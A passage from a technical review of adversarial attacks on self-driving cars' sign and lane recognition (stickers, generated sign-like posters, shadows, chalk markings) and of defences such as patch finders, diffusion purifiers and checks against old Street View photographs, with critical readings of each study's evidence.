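where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation in the patch area, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are those in the ring. RLID does this to its feature maps, but brightness makes an easier example. Suppose the patch has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 50, and the ring has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A patch pixel of 200 then becomes 50/50 × 10 + 60 = 70. The area now has the right brightness and contrast but still contains the patch's pattern, which later layers have to replace.

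A repainted area could look right and still contain traces of the attack. During training, Chen and Wei therefore run the clean original $x$ and the repainted image $\hat{x}$ through VGG19, an existing image classifier, and penalise any difference between their feature maps:

$$\sum_{i} \beta_i \, \| V_i(x) - V_i(\hat{x}) \|_1 .$$

$V_i$ is the feature map of layer $i$, and the weight $\beta_i$ is larger for deeper layers, where an attack has more effect. Another network learns to tell repainted images from real ones, and RLID learns to produce images that this network cannot tell from real ones.

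Finding and repainting make conflicting demands on the encoder. To find the patch, the encoder needs only enough information for a yes or no at each pixel, while repainting needs detail about the image's content. Training everything together gave disappointing results, so Chen and Wei used four stages:

1. Train a temporary encoder with the two patch-finding decoders until they produce usable masks.
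2. Use those masks to train the main encoder with the repainting decoder.
3. Freeze the main encoder and adjust the patch-finding decoders to work with it.
4. Freeze the patch-finding decoders as well and train the repainting decoder again.

Under attack, classification accuracy reached 90% after 11 passes through the training data and peaked at 92% after 77.

### What RLID recovered

The main tests used 800 of the larger GTSRB images, each at least 90 pixels wide and high, with patches covering 5% of the image. Two of the three attacks, AdvP and Lavan, compute the patch's pattern. The third uses an ordinary sticker and searches only for the best place to put it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with RLID.

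| Classifier | Clean | Ordinary sticker | AdvP | Lavan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.4, 95.5 | 29.5, 83.9 | 45.1, 92.9 | 50.8, 92.9 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.6, 90.6 | 49.6, 79.9 | 11.9, 90.5 | 2.1, 88.6 |
| VGG19 | 97.0, 96.4 | 35.9, 78.3 | 19.4, 89.5 | 22.8, 87.9 |

The defence raised average accuracy under attack from 30% to 87% and lowered accuracy on clean signs by at most two percentage points. The best of three earlier defences reached 67% under attack but requires access to the classifier's internal layers.

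Under AdvP, ResNet-50's accuracy was 45.1% with no defence, 73.9% when RLID filled the patch with black, and 92.9% when RLID repainted it. But a repainted sign is partly a guess. If a patch covered both digits of a speed limit, RLID could paint in a plausible but wrong number.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later published a conference version under the same title, with a different author list. They report in the abstract that the method beats the best earlier one by 37%. In the 2023 results, the best earlier defence improved on no defence by 37 points, and RLID beat that defence by 20 points. The new figure may come from new tests, but the 20-point lead is safer to rely on.

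Chen and Wei trained and tested RLID on the same kinds of attack. A version trained on AdvP also worked well against Lavan, whose patches have a similar shape. Chen and Wei warn that protection drops sharply when a patch has an unfamiliar shape or smoother edges, but they give no figures. The thin ring that Ji and colleagues designed to match a sign's colours is probably such a patch.

They also tried an adaptive attack called BPDA, which runs the defence normally but replaces it with a simpler function when calculating gradients. ResNet-50 stayed 88 to 89% accurate. This is limited evidence of robustness, because BPDA is meant for defences whose gradients are unavailable or useless to an attacker. RLID consists mostly of ordinary network layers, so an attacker with a copy could probably calculate its gradients directly and design a patch that its search would miss.

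Results were weaker when the network also had to find the sign. On 50 cropped street scenes from TT100K, a Chinese dataset, the attacks cut a YOLOv4 detector's mean average precision from 0.89 to between 0.18 and 0.25. RLID raised it only to between 0.44 and 0.51. Chen and Wei expect RLID to do worse on large images with small signs, the kind a car's camera mostly produces.

### When the search finds only part of the patch

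Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, deal with a search that finds only some of the patch's pixels. A segmentation network first marks the pixels that it classifies as patch. A second step assumes that the patch is a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels and considers every possible position for it. It blacks out each square $Q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma ,$$

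where $d$ is the number of pixels on which the network's mask $\hat{M}$ and the square disagree. For example, suppose the patch is 10 pixels wide and the network marks 80 of its 100 pixels, plus 5 outside it. The mask and the true square then disagree on 25 pixels, or 0.25 of the square's area. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, the true square qualifies, and the defence covers the whole patch.

This guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's because it holds only if the segmentation network locates the patch closely enough, and there is no proof that it will. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, a patch 100 pixels wide cut a detector's mAP50 from 49.0% to 14.4%, and Segment and Complete raised it to 45.0%. An adaptive attack lowered that only to 44.0%, whereas it lowered the score with JPEG compression from 37.2% to 18.0%. Most of Segment and Complete's resistance came from training the segmentation network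 on patches designed to fool it. Without that training and the square-completing step, the defended detector scored 18.7% under the adaptive attack.

Liu and colleagues also used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 to 3 of the 138 test photographs. The patches rarely worked on this detector even without a defence.

Among newer defences, NAPGuard uses a separate object detector trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones. NutNet uses an autoencoder and treats areas that do not fit the patterns of ordinary images as patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such defences on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people from them. NAPGuard was the most accurate at finding patches, Segment and Complete was the fastest, and NutNet was the best at restoring the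 detection of people, although it later proved to have a serious flaw on signs.

### Repairing a sign lit by a projector

Beams and shadows may have soft edges, so they are harder to find than stickers. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeSign, which rebuilds the whole sign without searching for the altered area. SafeSign combines several images from different views, because the light should affect each one differently. Learned weights, known as an attention mechanism, determine how much each image contributes.

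Cao and colleagues needed many damaged signs to train it, so they used a second network to add disruptive patterns to clean signs. They limited the patterns to certain blocks of a grid and rewarded variety so that the network did not keep repeating one pattern.

Tests of SafeSign covered infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, using three sign datasets. Three recognisers averaged 94.7% accuracy on the repaired signs, 54.8 percentage points more than on the attacked ones. Repairing clean signs changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. SafeSign needed no more than six images per input.

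These results are hard to apply to a car because each input contains random images of the same type of sign, not successive photographs of one sign. SafeSign might therefore receive six different stop signs that the researchers had already grouped by their correct label, and clear lettering in one could make up for damage in the others. On the road, a fixed projector would light the same part of the same sign in every frame.

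SafeSign is also less independent of the recogniser than Cao and colleagues suggest. It is trained to reduce a recogniser's classification error, which requires gradients from that recogniser. A carmaker using a sealed recogniser would have to train SafeSign on a substitute and check that the repairs still worked with the sealed one.

### Using knowledge of the scene

Patch finders often erase harmless parts of an image. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute these errors to a lack of scene understanding and propose a defence called SATED, which uses a vision-language model, a model that can answer written questions about images. The prompt describes adversarial patches as small areas used to mislead a vision system that do not match the scene in style or meaning. The model lists suspicious areas, then rechecks any that seem to belong in the scene. Segment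 Anything, an existing segmentation model, traces the remaining areas, and an image generator repaints them. None of these models needs training on attacks.

In photographs of pedestrians with flower-patterned patches, SATED found 85% of the patches and marked harmless areas in 1% of the images. NutNet also found 85%, but it marked harmless areas in 99.7% of the images. Segment and Complete marked harmless areas in only 5.9% of the images, but it found only 4% of the patches, probably because its training had not included natural-looking ones. On APRICOT, SATED reduced the attack success rate to 2.25%, almost as low as Segment and Complete achieved after training on APRICOT.

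SATED has not been tested specifically on signs. Its experiments covered people, street scenes and APRICOT. Signs could be difficult for it because a real sign, like an adversarial patch, is a small, bold area that looks different from its surroundings, and an adversarial sticker on a sign could pass for normal graffiti. The paper gives no running time, but a car would have to run three large models on a suspicious image. The paper also reports that an adaptive attack had almost no effect, but does not explain how the attack worked.

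### Finding patches on a small computer

PatchBlock, described by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, uses simple statistics that an ordinary processor can calculate while the graphics chip runs the recogniser. It divides the image into squares 50 pixels wide and compares each one with its neighbours by calculating their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

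Here $p(x,y)$ is how often the pixel values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs on its own. The result is zero if the values in one square give no information about those in the next. Adversarial patches tend to produce unusually high results.

An isolation forest then picks out the unusual squares. It splits the data repeatedly, and a square that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably abnormal. PatchBlock uses singular value decomposition to rewrite each unusual square as a sum of basic patterns, then drops the weaker patterns to disrupt the attack without losing the whole area.

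On ImageNet, a patch reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from about 84% to zero, and PatchBlock restored it to 78%. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robots and vehicles, PatchBlock took about 0.2 seconds for each image 224 pixels wide, and nearly 0.8 seconds for person detection on images 416 pixels wide. Both times are longer than the 0.05 seconds between frames from a camera recording 20 frames a second.

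Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test signs or an adaptive attack. The squares could be too large for distant signs, which may be less than 50 pixels wide. A sticker on such a sign would fill only a small part of one square and might barely change the statistics.

### Pictures that recognisers detect as signs

All these defences assume that a patch looks different from its surroundings. DiffSign, an attack from November 2025, avoids that difference by making a complete picture that a recogniser detects as a sign but most people do not. It is an appearing attack, so the attacker does not have to touch a real sign and could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

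*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, describes DiffSign, which generates images from text prompts. The prompt keeps some features of a sign and changes the ones that matter most to people, for example by replacing the word STOP with a ghost. A program then adjusts the image until an object detector identifies it as the intended sign, while a second score keeps the image close to the prompt.

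The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m away, at several angles and in different light. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. It reported false 5 km/h limits in at least 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness, and false stop signs in 85% of frames in sunshine but only 48% at night. A few frames could still be enough to fool a car that stores the signs it detects.

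They then drove two production cars from leading brands past false speed limit and "children crossing" signs, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the false sign appeared on the dashboard or the central screen. The researchers checked only these displays, so the result does not show that either car would have braked. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for pictures made with two earlier methods, mainly because the detector recognised those too late.

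DiffSign's pictures look natural only by comparison with earlier attacks. In a survey of 121 people, 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 14% for older attacks that change individual pixels. 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign of the intended type, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

### Defences that erase real signs

Ma and colleagues tested three patch finders against DiffSign.

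| Defence | Attack success rate | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| Segment and Complete | 58% | not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard left genuine signs alone but seems to have barely reduced the attack's success rate, which was about 82% in digital tests on an undefended detector. The attack succeeded least often against NutNet, but NutNet is useless for driving because, with it in place, the recogniser was 11 times as likely to detect a false sign as a genuine one.

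NutNet does better on photographs of people than on signs because erasing a shop window does little harm when the goal is to find a pedestrian. A traffic sign, however, is itself a small area of strong colours with a sharp edge. DiffSign's pictures share these features, so a patch finder tends to erase both the real signs and the pictures, or keep both. NutNet's result on signs also shows why a defence needs testing on clean images of the objects it will protect.

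Five image filters did not solve the problem either. Four of them (JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, Gaussian noise and median blur) had already done badly against the dirty road patch. The fifth, non-local means, averages pixels whose surroundings look similar. At high strength, all except bit-depth reduction stopped some attacks, but enough still succeeded that Ma and colleagues considered none of them practical. DiffSign's pictures probably survive filtering because, like real signs, they consist of large shapes and blocks of colour.

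### Comparing the picture with its label

ContraNet, as described in *MixDefense* (2021), checks whether the image matches the recogniser's answer. A generative model trained on clean images rebuilds the input using the predicted label, and a second network measures how much the rebuilt image differs in meaning from the input. If a recogniser labels a painting of a ghost "stop", the rebuilt image should look more like a stop sign, and the difference reveals the attack.

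ContraNet detected the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people may not have been able to read it. Ma and colleagues do not report the number of pictures or how often ContraNet rejected genuine signs. Without that false-alarm rate, its success against the pictures without text is only promising, because NutNet also removed many of the false signs.

### What people and machines look for in a stop sign

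To find out which features matter, Ma and colleagues used DiffSign to make stop sign attacks with either one or all four features removed. They made three pictures of each kind and placed them in varied backgrounds. They compared the detector's results with the answers of 100 people.

| Feature removed | People who recognised a stop sign | Images in which the detector did |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
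| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

A lower figure suggests that the missing feature mattered more. With only three pictures of each kind, small differences, such as 69% versus 71%, mean little, but the gap between people and the detector is widest for text.

The detector's figures show how well an attacker can do without each feature, not how the detector recognises normal signs. The former is more useful to a defender. Because DiffSign optimised every picture to fool the detector, it could make up for a missing feature by strengthening others. This probably explains why the detector still reported a stop sign in 54% of images after all four features were removed.

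### Would reading the text help?

Ma and colleagues propose making recognisers rely more on text. An attacker would then have to include readable lettering, and people would be more likely to notice the false sign. Results from an earlier attack that also used an image generator support part of this argument. When its pictures included the word STOP, 68% of people thought they contained a real stop sign, compared with 26% when the word was missing.

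The weak point is the assumption that a network which relies on text reads it as people do. ContraNet seems to have relied heavily on text, and marks that people may not have been able to read misled it. An attacker could try the same against a recogniser trained to look for text. Ma and colleagues did not build such a recogniser, so it is not known how readable the lettering would have to be.

Many signs also have no text. One of the false signs that fooled a production car was "children crossing", which usually relies on a picture. Speed limit signs have digits, but these are hard to read from a distance, when the sign's shape and colour may already be clear. Requiring readable text could therefore delay the car's response to real signs, especially dirty or faded ones.

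A separate text reader placed after the recogniser would avoid retraining the recogniser. If the recogniser detected a stop sign 30 m away, the car could slow gently at first and brake harder once the reader had confirmed the word. But the car should not ignore a sign just because the text is missing, since anyone could then hide a real stop sign by painting over four letters.

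## Cleaning camera images with generative models

Defences that search for adversarial patches struggle with traffic signs because signs and patches look alike. Purification avoids the search by rebuilding the whole camera image with a generative model trained on ordinary pictures, in the hope that the model will reproduce the road and the signs but not the attack.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

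Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to ordinary images until no picture is left, and the network learns to estimate the noise at every stage. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned the last part of this process into a defence called DiffPure. It adds a limited amount of noise to the camera image, lets the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps, and passes the result to the protected network. The noisy image is

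$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\; z ,$$

where $x_a$ is the attacked image and $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The defender chooses $t^*$, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise). As $t^*$ rises, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0.

To remove the noise, the model repeatedly estimates the clean image behind a noisy image $x$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x + (1-\alpha)\, s(x)}{\sqrt{\alpha}} .$$

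The term $s(x)$, called the score, points in the direction in which images become more probable, so it pulls the result towards ordinary pictures.

The choice of $t^*$ determines which image details survive the noise. The table lists some brightness differences that a lane detector might meet, each divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Where this ratio is below 1, the noise in a single pixel is larger than the difference.

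| Difference from the road around it | $\alpha = 0.99$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation, 8 of 256 levels | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Worn lane line, 20 levels | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stain on a road patch, 50 levels | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Fresh lane line, 105 levels | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

No column in the table shows the stain hidden and the worn line still visible. Because the model combines many pixels, it can recover shapes from fainter traces than the table suggests, but this helps it recover a broad stain more than a thin, distant line. On signs, too, noise heavy enough to cover a sticker may also cover the digits of a speed limit, which the model would then have to guess.

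Noise alone would not remove even a faint attack. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, the attack lowered the score by 5. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it would still lower the score by 4.7, while the noise would typically change it by only 0.8. If the attack disappears, it does so in the second step, because the model tends not to redraw patterns that ordinary images do not contain.

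Nie and colleagues prove something about each side of the trade-off. Adding noise always brings the statistics of clean and attacked images closer together, unless they are already identical. But the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean original $x$ has an upper limit that grows with the noise:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma .$$

Here $\delta$ is the attack, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ rises from zero as $t^*$ does. The limit holds with high probability, and only if the score is bounded. The limit never falls below the size of the attack, so it does not guarantee that purification removes any of the attack.

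In practice, purifiers use 7.5 to 15% of the full noising process, according to *LightPure* (2024). With the most common noise schedule, that means $\alpha$ between about 0.79 and 0.94. *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise on CIFAR-10 steadily raised accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images.

Stronger purification does not always greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on shopping web pages read by AI agents. Raising the noise setting from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under attack from 33.3% to 75.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. A road sign that fills a few dozen pixels can probably lose less detail than a web page before it becomes unrecognisable.

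In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding the same amount of noise everywhere damages pixels that the attack did not exploit, so they vary the noise across the image. They report better results than most earlier purifiers. On the web pages, however, estimating from the image where to add noise, or how much, did not improve robustness.

### DiffPIR and autoencoders

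DiffPIR also uses a diffusion model, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration*, designed it to repair known kinds of damage, such as blur or missing areas. It starts from pure noise and repeats three steps, up to 100 times in their tests:

1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image $x_0$.
2. Adjust the estimate to fit the damaged image $y$, by finding the $x$ that minimises $\|y - H(x)\|^2 + \rho\,\|x - x_0\|^2$. $H$ is the operation that caused the damage, and $\rho$ sets how far to trust the model.
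3. Add noise back, slightly less than before.

The second step is an awkward fit for an attack, because nobody knows what $H$ should be. The simplest choice is to let $H$ leave the image unchanged, and the answer is then a weighted average:

$$x = \frac{y + \rho\, x_0}{1+\rho} .$$

Suppose an attack has raised a pixel from 110 to 118 and the model correctly estimates 110. With $\rho = 1$, the step returns 114, which restores half of the attack's change. With $\rho = 9$, it returns 110.8. The same step keeps real signs and lane lines in place, whereas DiffPure does not use the original image again after adding the noise.

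An autoencoder adds no noise and rebuilds the image in a single pass, which makes it much faster than either method. The designer sets the length of its code before training, which roughly fixes how much it removes, whereas a defender can adjust DiffPure's noise level at any time.

### An autoencoder for German signs

Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, tested autoencoders on GTSRB. Their classifier took images 50 pixels wide and was 98.8% accurate on clean images. FGSM reduced this to 25.5% at the largest perturbation, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM did.

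Martinović and colleagues trained one autoencoder on pairs of images, with the attacked version as input and the clean version as the desired output. The gains were modest, reaching at most about 10 percentage points under FGSM, at $\varepsilon = 0.04$, and about 30 points under PGD, at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. They call the FGSM result inadequate for a self-driving car. Even these gains may overstate the protection, because the autoencoder was trained on attacked images and they do not describe an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together.

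A second autoencoder, trained only on clean signs, served as an attack detector. It should reconstruct attacked signs poorly, so a large difference between input and output suggests an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it caught 93.9% of attacks, and 94.9% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false-alarm rate was about 5%. The detector worked poorly against smaller perturbations.

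To catch those, Martinović and colleagues trained a third autoencoder on the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, so this method needs access to the classifier's internals. Its detection rate rose from 72% to 100% as the perturbation grew, but it also flagged about 70% of clean signs. Flagging signs at random at that rate would catch about 70% of attacks, so a 72% detection rate is hardly better than chance.

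They consider the false alarms acceptable because a missed attack could make a car ignore a stop sign, while a false alarm only makes it respond cautiously. That argument might hold if false alarms were rare, but a car that responded cautiously to seven out of ten genuine signs would be unusable.

### DiffPIR on stop signs

Chen and colleagues compared DiffPIR with three filters in tests on a YOLOv8 model that detected only stop signs. The table gives mAP50 in per cent. "Randomisation" means random resizing, padding or added noise.

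| Attack | No defence | Median blur | Randomisation | Bit-depth reduction | DiffPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 70.2 | 99.5 |
| FGSM | 72.7 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 97.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 99.5 |
| RP2 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 93.7 |

DiffPIR had the best score in every row, but the rows are not equally informative. Versions of the detector that Chen and colleagues retrained for another experiment scored about 99.5% on clean images. If the original detector scored similarly, then Auto-PGD, the automatic version of PGD and the strongest standard attack in the set, lowered its score by only about 4 points. Recovering those points shows that DiffPIR did not damage the stop signs, but it shows little about how well DiffPIR works against a strong attack.

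Chen and colleagues say the attack was weak because detecting a single class is simple. That cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM lowered the same detector's performance by about 27 points.

The random-noise result is also less impressive than it looks, because diffusion models are trained to remove this kind of noise. The best evidence for DiffPIR is the FGSM result, where it recovered nearly all of the loss, about twice as much as median blur. Against RP2, the only attack in the table designed for physical stickers, DiffPIR recovered less than half of the roughly 10 points lost, and the detector still missed one stop sign in ten.

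The distance-estimation tests show a drawback of cleaning that the sign scores do not. For a car ahead at less than 20 m, DiffPIR cut OpenPilot's average error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 m to 5.0 m. But at 60 to 80 m, OpenPilot underestimated the distance by an average of 3.8 to 5.3 m after cleaning, whichever attack had been applied. Even with mild random noise, where the error had been only 0.14 m, cleaning made the car ahead seem 5.3 m closer. This bias hardly depends on the attack, so the cleaning itself probably causes it, in which case it would affect ordinary driving too. Chen and colleagues did not measure lane positions, but a cleaner that distorts distant cars could plausibly distort distant lane lines as well.

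DiffPIR took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 to 40 m. The filters took about 20 milliseconds. Other diffusion purifiers are getting faster. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports 1.08 seconds for an ImageNet image, 47 times faster than the best earlier method. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds, which is still longer than the 0.05 seconds between camera frames.

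### Attackers who know about the cleaner

None of these driving tests used an attack designed to survive the cleaning. Some tests on photographs did, and diffusion purifiers did well in the early ones. Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. Using a better adaptive attack, *ADBM* measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 45.8% under attack and 90.5% on clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a further fall to 16.8% when the evaluators controlled the random noise. That last figure is closer to a worst case, because a car could draw fresh noise for every frame and an attacker could not predict it.

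One reason for the early optimism is that diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly. Attackers using BPDA, the shortcut Chen and Wei used against their patch remover, often calculate gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works well enough for blurring and JPEG compression. It fails for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

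### Shadows that pass as normal

A purifier can only remove what looks out of place. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* describes MIRAGE, a May 2026 attack that exploits this limit by searching for plausible shadows and wet surfaces. Its target was MapTR, a network that turns images from six cameras into a map of road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings.

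MIRAGE makes its images with a diffusion model trained on driving scenes:

1. Convert each camera image into a latent code, a compact set of numbers from which the model can rebuild the scene.
2. Change the codes slightly, add noise for 30% of the full process and let the model remove it, while holding the true road layout fixed.
3. Run MapTR on the new images and calculate how to change the codes so that its errors grow.
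4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 30 rounds.

CLIP, a network that measures how well images match text, can steer the search towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The second step closely resembles DiffPure, so the attacked image has already been through the kind of process that is supposed to clean it.

The researchers tested two attack goals, each on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. The first goal was to make MapTR miss real boundaries. Before any attack, MapTR detected an average of 8.14 boundaries per scene. The table shows how many it detected after each attack and after the attacked images were cleaned.

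| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (PGD) | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

The three cleaners recovered 54 to 81% of the boundaries lost to pixel noise, but only 19 to 36% of those lost to MIRAGE. The simple median filter did slightly better than DiffPure in every row. These attacks were not designed to get past the cleaners, so recovery from pixel noise might be lower against an attacker who plans for them. On the shopping pages in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an attacker who allowed for JPEG compression cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%.

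DiffPure did much better when the attack was meant to add false boundaries. MIRAGE raised the average count by 1.88 boundaries per scene, and DiffPure removed about 78% of that increase, compared with 32% for the median filter and 7% for JPEG. These counts don't distinguish false boundaries from real ones, so a cleaner could also have lowered them by removing real boundaries. Images with the roadside patch provide a rough control, because the patch barely changed the count when it was meant to add boundaries. DiffPure left the count for those images almost unchanged, at 8.96 compared with 8.91 before cleaning, so it probably wasn't removing many real boundaries.

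### The assumption behind cleaning

Like the simple filters, DiffPure relies on the attack looking unnatural. It moves the image towards more probable images, which removes the attack only if the attack made the image improbable. A road with an unusual shadow is already a probable image, so there is no reason for the score to point towards the same road without the shadow, and the model redraws the shadow along with everything else.

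DiffPure's success against the false boundaries suggests that some of MIRAGE's images were less natural than intended. Two vision-language models rated 80 to 84% of MIRAGE's images as realistic, compared with 97 to 99% of the clean images. Their ratings of individual images often differed, and no people rated the images. A real shadow on a road has no traces of an image generator for DiffPure to remove, so 78% may be an overestimate for physical attacks.

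The harm to driving is harder to judge. The researchers report that the boundaries MIRAGE removed disrupted 96% of planned routes, but they count any increase in a route's calculated cost as a disruption. The roadside patch scored 95% by that measure, although it removed far fewer boundaries. A better indication of harm is that 52% of the routes planned under MIRAGE crossed a road boundary that MapTR had detected in the clean images.

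### Chalk on a closed road

To see whether such patterns work outside a computer, the researchers mounted a 360-degree camera on a Tesla Model 3 and recorded a private university road. They ran MIRAGE on the recording, this time asking for "patterns on the ground". Two people then copied the rough shape and position of the patterns onto the asphalt in chalk, and the car drove past again.

With the pattern meant to remove markings, MapTR no longer detected the central divider but still found both road boundaries. With the other pattern, it falsely reported a pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of boundary on the right. This second result only loosely matches the goal, because one of the false detections was a crossing rather than a boundary.

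The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it should be treated as no more than that. They describe only one chalked pass for each pattern and no control with random chalk marks, which might also have confused MapTR. The time of day differed from the original recording, so the change in light could explain part of the effect. MapTR processed the footage afterwards and did not control the car, and the Tesla's own software was not involved. The researchers did not try to clean the chalk footage. A purifier would probably not have removed the chalk, because it was really on the road.

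### What ordinary shadows already do

This kind of error can occur without an attacker. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples, though most of the misses were small. LanEvil++, a driving-simulator benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives a more controlled measure for lane detectors. The table shows the average losses across seven detectors, in percentage points.

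| Change to the scene | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic covering the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

The losses depended heavily on severity, which these averages don't show. The mildest of five levels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and F1 by 6.9, while the most severe lowered them by 19.1 and 33.9.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect on driving. In a simulator, tyre marks led OpenPilot to hit a wall. On a tabletop course, a small robot steered by LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs on normal roads and 9 of 40 with artificial shadows or road damage. The robot moved at 0.2 m/s with a very simple steering rule, so its crash rate does not apply to cars, but its errors had the same source. Shadows and reflections hid parts of the lane lines, so LaneATT misplaced the centre of the lane.

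The defences tested all changed how the detectors were trained, and the best improved accuracy by 4.2% on average. The tests did not include an image purifier, and it is unclear how one should handle scenes with shadows, reflections or glare. A purifier trained on ordinary driving images would keep shadows and reflections, because they are a normal part of those images. A designer could instead train one to turn every scene into a dry, evenly lit road. It might then soften the edge of a shadow, but where glare hides a lane line completely, the car would have to steer by a line the purifier had guessed from where lines usually are.

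A single image may not contain enough information to distinguish false lines, such as the stripes of sunlight that misled a Honda Civic, from painted ones. MIRAGE suggests checking whether a shadow fits the sun's position and the time of day, comparing successive frames, or using lidar or radar, which are unaffected by changes in light.

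## Checking a sign or lane against independent evidence

Purifiers, patch finders and lane verifiers can find little evidence of an attack when the altered camera image looks normal. If the car also checks the image against independent evidence, such as an old photograph or a stored map, detection depends much less on how natural the attack looks and much more on whether that evidence is correct and describes the same place.

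### Old photographs of the same sign

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) proposes checking a sign against older images from Google Street View, which go back to 2007. The car uses its position to fetch three earlier photographs of the sign ahead. It runs its ordinary classifier on those and on the current image, then takes the majority label. The classifier does not change, so the defence is model-agnostic.

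The test used five American signs and LISA-CNN, the small classifier from the RP2 sticker experiments. The attack added a dark polygon to the current image, like the shadow of a tree or building, and a search program looked for the most damaging shape and position. LISA-CNN misclassified all five shadowed signs, with confidence between 78 and 94%. These were the four votes on the stop sign:

| Photograph | Label | Confidence |
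|---|---|---|
| Current, with the shadow | Pedestrian crossing | 85% |
| November 2020 | Stop | 77% |
| July 2019 | Stop | 86% |
| October 2016 | Stop | 87% |

"Stop" wins by three votes to one. The vote gave the right label for all five signs, while a version of LISA-CNN trained on shadowed signs got only two right.

Etim reports this as 100% effectiveness, but a test on five signs is weak evidence. A defence that worked on only 55% of signs would still succeed on all five in about one in 20 such tests.

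The test also provides almost no evidence about shadows, because any other attack on the current image would have led to the same result. The attack changed only that image, which has one vote in four, so the defence was bound to succeed if LISA-CNN classified the three old photographs correctly, as it did for all 15.

The vote therefore depends on how accurately the classifier reads old photographs. LISA-CNN classified 91% of unattacked signs correctly in the RP2 experiments. If it were equally accurate on old photographs and its errors were independent, it would classify all three correctly for 0.91³, or 75%, of signs. For another 22%, it would classify two correctly, and the vote could end in a two-two tie, for which the paper gives no rule. Accuracy may be higher on Street View photographs, because most are taken on clear, sunny days.

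### When the photographs are out of date

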